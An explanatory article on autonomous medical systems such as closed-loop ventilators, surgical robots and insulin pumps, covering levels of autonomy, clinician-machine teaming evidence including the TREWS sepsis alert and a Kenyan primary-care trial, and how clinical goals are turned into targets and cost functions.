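# Human-machine teaming and goal alignment in autonomous medical systems

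## Autonomous medical systems and the people who work with them

An autonomous medical system is a device or program that selects and carries out clinical actions within set limits without a person approving each one. Examples include ventilators that adjust a newborn's oxygen and robots that mill bone for a knee implant. People still set each system's limits, watch it work and step in when it stops. Researchers in human-machine teaming study how a person and a machine can work on a common task when the work of each depends on the other's. Goal alignment is how closely the goals a system pursues match what the people it serves want from it.

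Autonomous medical systems differ from two older kinds of medical technology, decision support and fixed automation. Decision support only advises. A program may warn of a dangerous drug combination, but the prescriber still signs or cancels the order. Fixed automation repeats a set action, so an infusion pump set to 5 millilitres an hour delivers that amount whether the patient's blood pressure is rising or collapsing. An autonomous system chooses an action based on the patient's condition and carries it out itself.

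A single device can regulate both itself and the patient. A ventilator regulates itself when it holds the oxygen content of its gas at the value on the dial. It regulates the patient when it changes that value in response to the oxygen in the patient's blood.

### The main kinds of system

A closed-loop controller measures a bodily variable and automatically adjusts a treatment to keep the variable near a target. In *Technical considerations for medical devices with physiologic closed-loop control technology*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes three parts: sensors that take the measurement, an algorithm that calculates the correction, and actuators that deliver or remove a drug, a gas or energy.

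Ventilation is a well-studied case. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* (von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which a clinician reads the patient's oxygen saturation, compares it with a target and changes the ventilator settings. When she leaves the bedside, the settings stay the same even if oxygen falls. An automatic controller calculates the difference between the target and the measured value, called the error, and changes the settings to reduce it. The most common design adds three terms, which are proportional to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The clinician now chooses the target (a saturation of 88–95%, say) and monitors. Targets seldom change, so the controller mostly corrects for disturbances such as a stiffening lung or a disconnected tube. Three oxygen controllers first tried in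 newborns have reached the market. In studies that measured time spent at the target, automatic control did as well as manual control or better, though the comparisons the paper tabulates enrolled only 6 to 14 patients each.

Surgical robots are far more familiar, and most are not autonomous. Almost a quarter of operations in the United States use one, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025). The best-known model, Intuitive's da Vinci, copies the movements a surgeon makes at a console. With Think Surgical's TSolution One, software drafts a plan from the patient's anatomy, and the robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches (Lee, Baker and colleagues, *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, 2024).

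An autonomous diagnostic program issues results without a doctor reading them first. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and returns either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to repeat the test in a year. The program performs no physical procedure, but its result initiates care. If a specialist checked each photograph before the result was issued, the same software would be decision support.

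A language-model agent is a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) that can act through other software, such as a hospital's ordering system. It may draft a prescription for a doctor to sign. It becomes autonomous when the prescription takes effect without that signature, as renewals do in a pilot program in Utah.

The remaining kind serves medics who have no hospital within reach, and the US military pays for much of the research. At the University of Pittsburgh, the Trauma Care in a Rucksack (TRACIR) project produced ReFit, a closed-loop algorithm that uses readings from a catheter in an artery to guide treatment for severe blood loss. The team has tested it on bleeding animals, stationary and in transit by ground and air, according to Procyk in *Pitt Event Hosts AI, Defense and Critical Care Experts*. Its successor, CRUISE, is less autonomous than ReFit. It is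 semi-autonomous and supports human decisions rather than replacing them.

A project at the University of Utah and partner institutions has moved from decision support to an autonomous medical system for treating bleeding patients. Johnson (2026) reports in *Precision Automated Critical Care Management (PACC-MAN)* that from 2015 to 2018 the software detected a need, recommended an action and waited for someone to press a button. Since 2018 it has adjusted fluids and blood-pressure drugs itself within clinical limits, and the medic intervenes only when its behaviour looks wrong. Engineers describe this change as moving the human from "in the loop", approving each step, to "on the loop", supervising. The platform can also run blood transfusions and inflate a balloon catheter that limits bleeding from inside a vessel.

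Johnson reports more than 200 large-animal studies. In some of them, the closed-loop system reached the same resuscitation endpoints as surgeons at the bedside. One revision of the algorithm cut the fluid given from 67.5 to 37.5 millilitres per kilogram. All of this evidence comes from the developers' animal studies, and Johnson co-founded Certus Critical Care, which contributes to the project.

Other military work is at an earlier stage. *Heads-Up, Hands-Off Medic-Robot Teaming with Foundation Models and Agentic AI* (Handelman, 2026) describes robots that a medic would direct by speech and by stating a goal, without a joystick. Handelman's group at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory has shown limited conversation and coordinated movement, and is now extending this work to casualty scenarios with manikins.

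### Levels of autonomy

In *Medical robotics*, a group of roboticists and surgeons proposed six levels of autonomy for medicine, similar to the numbered scale carmakers use to grade self-driving vehicles (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017).

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | Follows commands | Controls every movement | Remotely operated robot |
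| 1. Robot assistance | Guides or supports a movement | Keeps continuous control | Software barriers that constrain an instrument |
| 2. Task autonomy | Performs a task that a person starts | Gives separate commands, monitors, intervenes | Suturing where the surgeon has indicated |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Generates strategies and performs one without close oversight | Selects or approves the strategy | Powered leg prosthesis |
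| 4. High autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises, as a qualified doctor | A "robotic resident" |
| 5. Full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | Nothing | None in 2017 |

The largest change comes between Levels 1 and 2, where the surgeon's control goes from continuous, like steering, to discrete, with the surgeon giving an instruction and the machine producing the movements. Autonomous medical systems, as defined here, therefore begin at Level 2. Not all of the original examples fit their levels well. Level 3 requires a person to select or approve a strategy, yet the leg prosthesis at that level adjusts without any direct attention from its wearer.

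Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 database records on devices and identified 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023, either as new products or with added functions. They placed 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. The three at Level 3 were the bone-milling TSolution One, a robot that positions needles for prostate biopsy, and a robot that harvests hair follicles for transplant. Manufacturers reported machine learning to the FDA for only two robots, where it helped with tasks such as moving the camera and taking measurements. The robots' autonomy came mostly from planning software and feedback control. Clinical test data accompanied 19 of the robots, including all three at Level 3 but only 13 of the 42 at Level 1.

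These counts depend on who is grading, so anyone who quotes a level needs to say whose scale it comes from. Lee and colleagues used a version of the scale that starts at Level 1, so they put the da Vinci at Level 1, while the original definitions put it at Level 0. In line with those definitions, *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at Level 0. There is a more serious disagreement over bone milling, which is Level 3 in the FDA review and Level 4 in *Surgery 4.0*. *Surgery 4.0* also gives Level 4 to the lasers that reshape the cornea. For bone milling, Level 3 fits the 2017 wording better, because a robot that cuts to a plan the surgeon has validated makes no medical decision during the cut.

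### From excised organs to living animals

Machine learning could change this, because a robot that learns from demonstrations needs no fixed plan. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from a group led from Johns Hopkins University, is the most-discussed test. It covers one phase of gallbladder removal, an operation that surgeons in the United States perform about 700,000 times a year. The phase consists of placing clips on the duct and the artery and cutting between them.

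The software drives a da Vinci robot and has two layers. Every three seconds, the upper layer processes the five latest camera frames and produces the next task in plain words, a flag that shows whether the robot has made an error, and a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The flag determines whether the lower layer receives the task or the correction. The lower layer uses that instruction and the camera images to generate about two seconds of arm movement. Because the layers communicate in ordinary language, a surgeon can also correct the robot by speaking.

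For training, the team recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders outside the body. In some, the operator deliberately put the robot into a failed state, such as a missed grasp, and then demonstrated how to recover. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), this was done because errors compound over a long procedure. If each of the phase's 17 tasks succeeded 99% of the time and the robot could never recover, all 17 would succeed only 84% of the time.

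The robot then completed the 17 tasks on eight gallbladders that were not included in its training. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, also reports how the components performed. The upper layer predicted the next task with 97% accuracy and whether a correction was needed with 95% accuracy, but it chose the right correction only 70% of the time. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took nearly 41% longer.

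The ZME Science headline *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* overstates this. The robot performed one phase of the operation, and people loaded the clips and changed the tools. The tissue did not bleed or move with breathing. With eight successes in eight attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 31%, at 95% confidence. The experiment does show that a learned system can detect and correct its own small errors through a long sequence, which earlier surgical automation rarely had to do.

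Living animals are a harder test. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο χειρουργείο* recounts that the same Johns Hopkins group operated on the intestine of a live pig in 2022 with an older robot, STAR. STAR could follow near-infrared markers on the tissue but adapted poorly to change. In December 2025 the Chinese company MicroPort MedBot reportedly removed a gallbladder from a live pig with a robot that completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt. Quast notes in *No Hands on Deck*, an article for the patent firm Mewburn Ellis, that no peer-reviewed paper had followed. She also describes ARISE, a Chinese Academy of Sciences robot for injections inside the eye. Its developers reported in January 2026 that every injection succeeded, in both excised pig eyes and living animals, with positioning errors about 80% smaller than with manual injection.

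*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) is more detailed. It covers appendix removal in four live rabbits on a single day. A learned policy controlled the instruments from the approach to the final cut with an electrically heated tool. It succeeded in three animals, running for between 14.7 and 34.2 seconds in each. In the fourth, safety software that enforces the robot's joint limits stopped the arm as control passed to the policy, before the instruments had touched tissue under its control. Under the policy, the instruments never deviated by more than 0.84 millimetres from their fixed point of entry into the body, against a limit of 5 millimetres. These results show that a learned policy can perform this task, but a trial of four animals on one day provides very little evidence about how often it would fail.

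Evidence from human patients is even more limited. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in human patients. Horizon Surgical has tested a cataract robot in a first human trial. ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* describes software that identifies the tissues of the eye and guides the robot's arms, but a surgeon operated with it. Patients do undergo autonomous bone milling, but robots that learn their movements from demonstrations are still being tested in animal laboratories.

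### A hard case: the insulin pump

A common treatment for type 1 diabetes joins a glucose sensor to an insulin pump. Every few minutes, an algorithm reads the sensor and raises or lowers the flow of insulin. It runs all night with no one watching, but at dinner the wearer has to enter an estimate of the carbohydrate in the meal. Insulin under the skin acts more slowly than food does, so a controller that waits for glucose to rise will dose too late.

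No single level fits this device. Overnight it resembles Level 4, because it chooses insulin doses, which is a medical decision. But a doctor supervises a Level 4 system, and here the only person present is the sleeping patient. Level 5 doesn't fit either, because a Level 5 system needs no human and this one needs the wearer to announce meals. When the wearer does so and accepts the suggested dose, the pump carries out a task that a person started, which is Level 2.

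*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes an international technical report on medical electrical equipment that divides autonomy more finely, into four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. At night the pump performs all four and sounds an alarm to wake the wearer if it detects a problem. At dinner the wearer supplies the information the pump uses to generate a dose, then selects that dose by accepting it. The pump delivers the dose, and both monitor the result.

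Autonomy is thus a property of a function at a particular time, and a label for the whole device obscures when a person's contribution is essential. A wearer who hears that the pump is "automatic" may not realize that they still need to announce meals. The level of autonomy also doesn't measure danger. Lee and colleagues point out that risk depends on the procedure, so a Level 3 robot that cuts a thigh bone can do much more harm than one that harvests hair.

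### The people around the machine

A person who wears an insulin pump is both patient and operator. In a hospital, several people divide these roles. The patient bears the consequences and may be unconscious. The bedside clinician chooses the target and can override the machine. If there is a network, a remote supervisor may monitor treatment, but PACC-MAN's software runs entirely on the device because its designers expect to lose communications in war. The hospital buys the system and decides how many staff to assign to it. The manufacturer writes the algorithm and sets the limits within which everyone else can adjust it.

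An autonomous medical system can have several principals, the people or bodies whose goals it is meant to serve. They may disagree, so it is an open question whose goals the system serves. Even if they agree, the system may not serve their goals, because it works only toward the targets its makers have specified. Von Platen and colleagues give the example of a ventilation controller, which may hold carbon dioxide exactly at the level the clinician set by forcing in volumes of air that injure the lung.

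Medics must also decide when to trust the system. Trust here means being willing to risk harm from a system's actions because one expects it to act well. Under PACC-MAN's rule, the medic intervenes when the algorithm contradicts clinical intuition. This protects the patient only when the medic's intuition is more reliable than the algorithm. Johnson notes that combat medics have no intensive-care training, so when the two disagree about the patients the system is intended for, the algorithm may be right.

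The last question is who takes over and how quickly they can do so. The one failure among the four rabbits occurred when control passed between person and machine, with a surgeon present and expecting the handover. Someone wearing an insulin pump may have to take over at three in the morning, woken by an alarm and with blood glucose already low.

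## What makes a clinician and a machine a team

A person and a machine are a team when they depend on each other, which researchers call interdependence. Bocklisch and Huchler (2023), in *Humans and cyber-physical systems as teammates?*, take the idea from Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study how people work with autonomous machines.

Other definitions are less clear about what counts as a team. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey of the field by Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), defines collaboration as people and machines working toward shared goals through interaction. Its definition of teaming is nearly the same: a partnership that pursues a shared objective through interaction and communication. Madni and Madni define teaming as an arrangement that uses each member's strengths and avoids their limitations. Unlike interdependence, this definition requires the team to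 work well, so a doctor and a program that hindered each other would not count as a team.

### Tools, supervision and teams

With a tool, dependence is one-way. A nurse relies on a fixed-rate infusion pump, but once she has set it, the pump's work no longer depends on hers.

When a surgeon supervises a robot milling bone to a plan she has approved, the robot cuts the same way whether she is attentive or distracted, until she stops it. Bocklisch and Huchler describe where this kind of supervision led in a factory, where researchers spent three years following the development of a robot that wires control cabinets. The engineers first imitated how people do the job and aimed for full automation, which proved too complex. Workers waited beside the robot, stepped in whenever it made a mistake, and lost skills. The engineers eventually stopped trying to replace the workers and redesigned the workplace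 around what the workers did well. They called the result a "supertool", although it was closer to a team than the earlier arrangement.

In a team, each side's next step depends on what the other has just done. An insulin pump and its wearer work this way at dinner: the pump suggests a dose based on a carbohydrate estimate, and the wearer may recheck the estimate if the dose looks odd. Overnight, they interact only through the pump's alarm.

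Suppose a language-model agent drafts prescriptions and a doctor signs them. If she compares each draft with what she learned from the patient, her knowledge affects the treatment. If she signs without reading, the agent is in effect prescribing alone. Her signature makes the hospital's records look the same in both cases.

### Observable, predictable, directable

Bocklisch and Huchler report that Johnson and Bradshaw set three requirements for a team partner: people must be able to observe, predict and direct its behaviour. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) defines each requirement for engineers. It comes from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government.

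The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a hospital alert for sepsis, provides clinical examples of human-machine teaming. In sepsis, a body-wide inflammatory response damages the organs, and many patients die. TREWS uses machine learning to estimate a patient's risk from the hospital record. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes its design. TREWS supports clinicians' decisions, but an autonomous medical system has to meet the same requirements.

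A system is **observable** when people can follow what it is doing and what information its output is based on. The TREWS page lists the measurements in the model and stars the most important ones. To find these, the developers replace each value with the population average and calculate how much the predicted risk changes. A doctor could then see that an alert is based mainly on a test result she knows is misleading for this patient.

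**Predictable.** Clinicians need to be able to predict what the system will do next and where the situation is heading if nothing changes. Clinicians asked the TREWS developers not to send alerts on estimated risk alone, so the system waits for a sign of organ dysfunction. A clinician who receives an alert can therefore expect to find something to check at the bedside. Alerts come later as a result, but Henry and colleagues argue that clinicians may reject a prediction that comes too early for them to verify, and lose trust in the system. An autonomous ventilator would need to provide more information, for example its next change in oxygen and the expected saturation, so that a nurse would notice if the patient departed from the forecast.

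A system is **directable** when people can change its priorities, override it or stop it. A clinician can confirm a TREWS alert, dismiss it or pause it until more information arrives. The rule-based alert that TREWS replaced gave doctors much less control. One physician complained that it kept prompting them to repeat a lactate test even after they had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. People can direct the SRT-H surgical robot by giving it spoken corrections while it works.

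### Shared mental models

Team members also need compatible ideas of the job, which psychologists call a shared mental model. Chen and colleagues divide it into a task model, which covers goals and how to reach them, and a team model, which covers roles and what members can expect of each other. An insulin-pump wearer who doesn't realise they must announce meals may have a good task model (keep glucose in range) but has a faulty team model.

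The machine's half of the mental model consists of whatever its designers have encoded, such as a target, some limits and a list of events that require a person. Bocklisch and Huchler point out that designers can encode only expertise that people can put into words or that sensors can measure, so the machine's half will always omit some of what an experienced worker knows.

A shared model also goes out of date. If a medic gives a bag of fluid by hand and does not record it, a closed-loop resuscitation system will calculate its next dose from an incomplete history. McDermott and colleagues use the term common ground for the beliefs, assumptions and intentions that team members share, and say that both sides must constantly update it.

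### What clinicians said about working with TREWS

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at a 285-bed community hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. All of them had used TREWS for at least six months.

The clinicians described TREWS as a "second pair of eyes". It drew their attention to patients, alerted them when someone's condition changed and helped emergency staff decide whom to see first. Physicians said that an alert might make them consider another diagnosis, but they made the decision themselves and followed their own judgement when they disagreed. One emergency physician said that the system "can't help you with what it can't see", referring to information that clinicians had and TREWS lacked.

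None of the clinicians fully understood the machine learning, and some wrongly believed that TREWS checked measurements against fixed thresholds, as the old alert did. They still used it, and they came to trust it by watching how it behaved with different patients and because colleagues or department heads recommended it. Some wanted to know whether the patients in the validation studies resembled their own. Clinicians also valued being able to question the developers and have the alert adjusted to their unit. Explanations of individual alerts, including the starred measurements that were the plainest attempt to make TREWS observable, mattered less to their trust, partly because they had little time to explore them.

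Several of them also worried that some colleagues would stop assessing patients and let the tool decide. Others feared that regulators would use such systems to standardise care, even where a clinician disagreed with the alert.

Over two years at five hospitals, clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 TREWS alerts, whereas users of most earlier systems responded to between 6% and 45%. The interviews help explain why people used TREWS, but they can't show that it improved decisions. The researchers interviewed only 20 people, all from one hospital, who had agreed to talk. The researchers had also helped develop the system, and the paper lists a company, Bayesian Health, among its authors' affiliations.

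### The objection to calling a machine a teammate

The word "teammate" brings expectations from human teams, including mutual trust and goodwill. Bocklisch and Huchler argue that a machine cannot have goodwill, and that trust with a machine cannot be mutual because trust involves risking harm and a machine has almost nothing to lose. In their view, a patient who trusts a surgical robot is really trusting the people and institutions behind it.

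Bocklisch and Huchler still keep the idea of teaming, but without mutual trust and goodwill. They retain the features that do not require a mind: abilities that differ in useful ways, shared knowledge and goals, and limits on what the machine does alone. Johnson and Bradshaw's three requirements also still apply, because engineers can test each one without asking whether the machine cares about anyone.

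This reply works for design, but it does not justify everything the word "teammate" suggests. A human colleague who came to adjust the oxygen might notice that the patient's leg was swelling and mention it, but an oxygen controller responds only to the measurements its designers connected to it. A machine also cannot be held responsible for a bad outcome. McDermott and colleagues hold that people remain accountable for how the system performs, which is one of their reasons for requiring an override. "Teammate" fairly describes how a clinician and a machine divide their work, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the machine cares about the patient or bears responsibility.

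### When the team does better than the machine

Advocates of teaming often make the stronger claim that a clinician with a machine is safer than either alone. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* cites growing evidence that clinicians and machines can achieve better clinical performance together than separately. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary in a radiology journal, urges developers to build teammates instead of pursuing full autonomy, although it accepts autonomy for low-risk work such as reporting normal chest X-rays. It cites a Stanford study in which researchers combined the best program for each diagnostic step. The combination was right in 67.7% of cases, compared with 77.4% for a system of weaker but better-integrated programs. This shows that combining the best individual programs doesn't always produce the best system, but the study combined only machines,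 so it is not evidence that adding a clinician helps.

Professional bodies also favour keeping the clinician in charge. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", and the American College of Physicians holds that AI should support physicians' judgement without replacing it. But epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of an article in the medical journal JAMA, raises the possibility that a physician's supervision sometimes makes the result less accurate.

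A short calculation shows when that happens. Suppose a machine produces an output for each case and a clinician reviews it. Let

- *p* be the probability that the machine is right,
- *c* be the share of the machine's errors that the clinician catches,
- *f* be the share of its correct outputs that the clinician wrongly overrides.

The machine is wrong in a proportion 1 − *p* of cases, and the clinician rescues *c*(1 − *p*) of them. It is right in a proportion *p*, and the clinician spoils *fp* of those. The team's accuracy is therefore

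*p* + *c*(1 − *p*) − *fp*

and the team beats the machine only if *c*(1 − *p*) > *fp*.

If a machine is right 90% of the time, and a clinician catches 30% of its errors but wrongly overrides 5% of its correct outputs, the team will do worse than the machine alone. In 100 cases, the machine makes 10 errors, and the clinician corrects 3 of them. She also wrongly overrides 4.5 of the 90 correct outputs, so the team gets 88.5 cases right instead of 90.

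With the same clinician, the result depends on how good the machine is:

| Machine alone, correct in 100 | Rescued | Spoiled | Team, correct in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 75.5 |
| 80 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 82.0 |
| 90 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 88.5 |
| 98 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 93.7 |

This clinician stops helping once the machine is right more than about 86% of the time. For a clinician to help, the ratio of her catch rate to her rate of wrong overrides, *c*/*f*, must exceed *p*/(1 − *p*). When the machine is right 90% of the time, that ratio must be more than nine, but this clinician's is only six.

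TREWS is at the other end of the range, with clinicians confirming sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. If those confirmations were correct, an autonomous version that treated every patient it flagged would have treated 62 in 100 wrongly. A reviewer could easily improve on that, because she would only need to catch false alerts at more than about 0.6 times the rate at which she wrongly overrode correct ones.

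The calculation assumes that the clinician corrects every error she catches, but she may see that a dose is wrong and choose another wrong dose. If she corrected only two of the three errors she caught in the worked example, the team's score would fall to 87.5. The calculation also treats *c* and *f* as fixed. As machines improve, the remaining errors may be harder to spot, and clinicians may check less carefully because of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's wrong output.

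A team can also be safer than the machine alone while being less accurate. In the worked example, the clinician introduces three errors for every two she corrects. The team would still do less harm than the machine if the errors she corrects were, on average, more than one and a half times as harmful as those she introduces. That could be true of a clinician who stops tenfold overdoses and occasionally rejects a sensible small adjustment.

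### Evidence on team performance

To show complementarity, meaning that the team does better than both the clinician alone and the machine alone, a study must measure all three. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant comparison is instead between physicians with AI and physicians without it, partly because regulators require human oversight. That comparison is reasonable where the law rules out unsupervised use. It doesn't help decide whether a system should act without approval, because a team can do better than the clinician and still do worse than the machine. For example, a clinician who scores 80% alone would improve with the 90% machine from the worked example, but the machine would still score higher alone.

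Experiments have mostly found this pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish strong synergy, which is complementarity, from weak synergy, in which the combination beats only one of its members. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and expressed each as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in these results, combining people with AI brought a gain of 0.46 where the people were better and a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better. In the table above, the clinician's input likewise goes from helping to hurting as the machine improves.

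Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, so the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Again, people did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the second figure is based on much less data. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

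Both analyses cover many kinds of tasks, while Liu and colleagues analysed 52 studies specifically of clinicians working with AI. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a physician's opinion article in the Hindustan Times, reports that clinicians using AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. Fewer than half of the teams did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone, and some did worse. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

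*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. Documentation improved, but factual error rates stayed at roughly 26–36%. ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses* describes a more favourable result. In a study of more than 2,100 clinical cases, mixed groups of physicians and language models were more accurate than physicians or models alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes. This matters for the inequality because a clinician who makes the same mistakes as the machine will catch few of its errors.

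A fair test of a team must use the same machine on both sides of the comparison. In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues compared a language model with physicians who had used an older model. Any gap between their results reflects both the physicians' effect and the difference between the two models, so it cannot show that the physicians made their own model's results worse.

Some studies record both a clinician's initial diagnosis and the final decision made after seeing the AI's output. Researchers can then count directly how often the output changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one (a rescued case) or a right one to a wrong one (a spoiled case). *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) uses seven such clinical studies, including one on endoscopy with 274 medical professionals. The AI in the endoscopy study was simulated, however, and its errors may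 not resemble those of a real system.

Nearly all this evidence concerns judgements, with little on patient outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies, most of which reported benefits from teams. But the studies concentrated on interpreting diagnostic tests and usually measured short-term task performance.

### The Kenyan trial

A large randomised trial in Kenya, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), did follow patients. It enrolled 9,691 of them at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Their clinicians were clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor to consult. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use a program called AI Consult and 51 to work without it.

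AI Consult sends the officer's notes, without the patient's identity, to the language model GPT-4o. It displays green for no concerns, yellow for minor ones or red for critical ones, and the officer decides what to do. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes an officer who saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. After a yellow prompt to check his heart, she heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect.

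Family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the consultations. The odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult, and the odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study at the same chain of clinics, similarly found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

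Patients' outcomes did not clearly improve. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU reported this adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures. Adjustment mattered because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other.

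The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The results make an effect that large unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The clinics already audited their care regularly, which may have left less to improve, and patients' outcomes depend on much besides the consultation.

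The trial had no group in which GPT-4o worked alone, so it cannot test complementarity. The machine also reviewed the clinician's decisions, which reverses the roles in the calculation above. The same inequality applies if *p* is the clinician's accuracy, *c* the share of her errors that the alerts lead her to correct, and *f* the share of her correct decisions that they lead her to change to wrong ones.

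A panel of physicians examined 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet the officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. The calculation assumes that people correct every error they catch, but these findings suggest that benefit was lost in these clinics because many officers did not fully act on sound advice about a serious problem.

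## How clinical and patient goals are written into a machine

Goal alignment is difficult because designers and clinicians cannot program a goal like "a good life" into an insulin pump. They substitute things that a device can measure, so it is important to distinguish the goal from the target and the proxy.

The goal is what the person ultimately wants. A woman with type 1 diabetes may want to keep her eyesight, sleep through the night and drive to work without fear of passing out. The target is a measurable condition that clinicians expect to serve that goal, such as glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The proxy is the number the algorithm minimizes or maximizes. In an insulin pump, it might be the total amount by which forecast glucose falls outside the target range.

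A machine can meet a proxy goal without meeting the clinical goal it stands for. For example, if a glucose sensor reads too high, every forecast may be in range while the patient's real glucose is dangerously low.

A patient can also reach a treatment target without achieving the goal behind it. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (2008) reports on the Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes trial, which randomly assigned 10,251 people to a very low or a standard target for average glucose. The low-target group reached lower glucose levels, but 257 of them died, compared with 203 in the standard group, and the researchers stopped the intensive treatment early. A machine that held those patients exactly to the low target would have followed the trial's protocol while being poorly aligned with their wish to live longer.

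### When the principals disagree

Suppose a lorry driver with type 2 diabetes injects insulin at home. He most wants to avoid low glucose, which could make him confused or unconscious at the wheel. His doctor wants to lower his average glucose, because years of high glucose damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves. The clinic's managers want fewer appointments and more patients within the glucose range that an insurer uses to grade the clinic. Raising his insulin dose quickly would improve the clinic's figures and might protect his kidneys, but it would also make low glucose more likely while he is driving.

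No algorithm can remove this conflict, and whoever chooses the settings decides how to resolve it, perhaps without noticing. The physician writing in the Hindustan Times makes the related point that automating diagnosis cannot determine whether the patient can afford the treatment, can tolerate it, or even wants it.

### Targets and limits in automated insulin delivery

Many automated insulin systems use model predictive control, in which the algorithm forecasts the results of several possible doses before choosing one. Forecasting is necessary because insulin delivered under the skin takes about an hour to reach its peak effect. The system repeats the following steps every five minutes:

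1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose and sends the reading to the pump.
2. The algorithm estimates how much insulin from earlier doses is still active.
3. It uses a simple model of the body to forecast glucose under different plans for the next few doses.
4. It gives each plan a cost, using a formula called a cost function.
5. It chooses the plan with the lowest cost among those that stay within fixed limits.
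6. The pump delivers only the first dose of that plan. When the next reading arrives, the algorithm plans again.

*Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* (Ozaslan, Deshpande and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that forecasts 45 minutes ahead and plans five doses of insulin covering 25 minutes. It discards four of those doses when it recalculates, which keeps errors from building up.

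The cost function contains the proxy. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, use one with four parts. For a forecast glucose *g* and a dose *a*, the cost at each step is the sum of

- *L* × (70 − *g*)², if *g* is below 70,
- *H* × (*g* − 180)², if *g* is above 180,
- *A* × *a*²,
- *D* × (*a* − previous dose)².

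The first two parts penalise low and high glucose, the third penalises large doses, and the fourth penalises abrupt changes in dose. The designers choose the weights *L*, *H*, *A* and *D*. Glucose within the range adds no penalty, so forecasts of 75 and 175 count as equally good.

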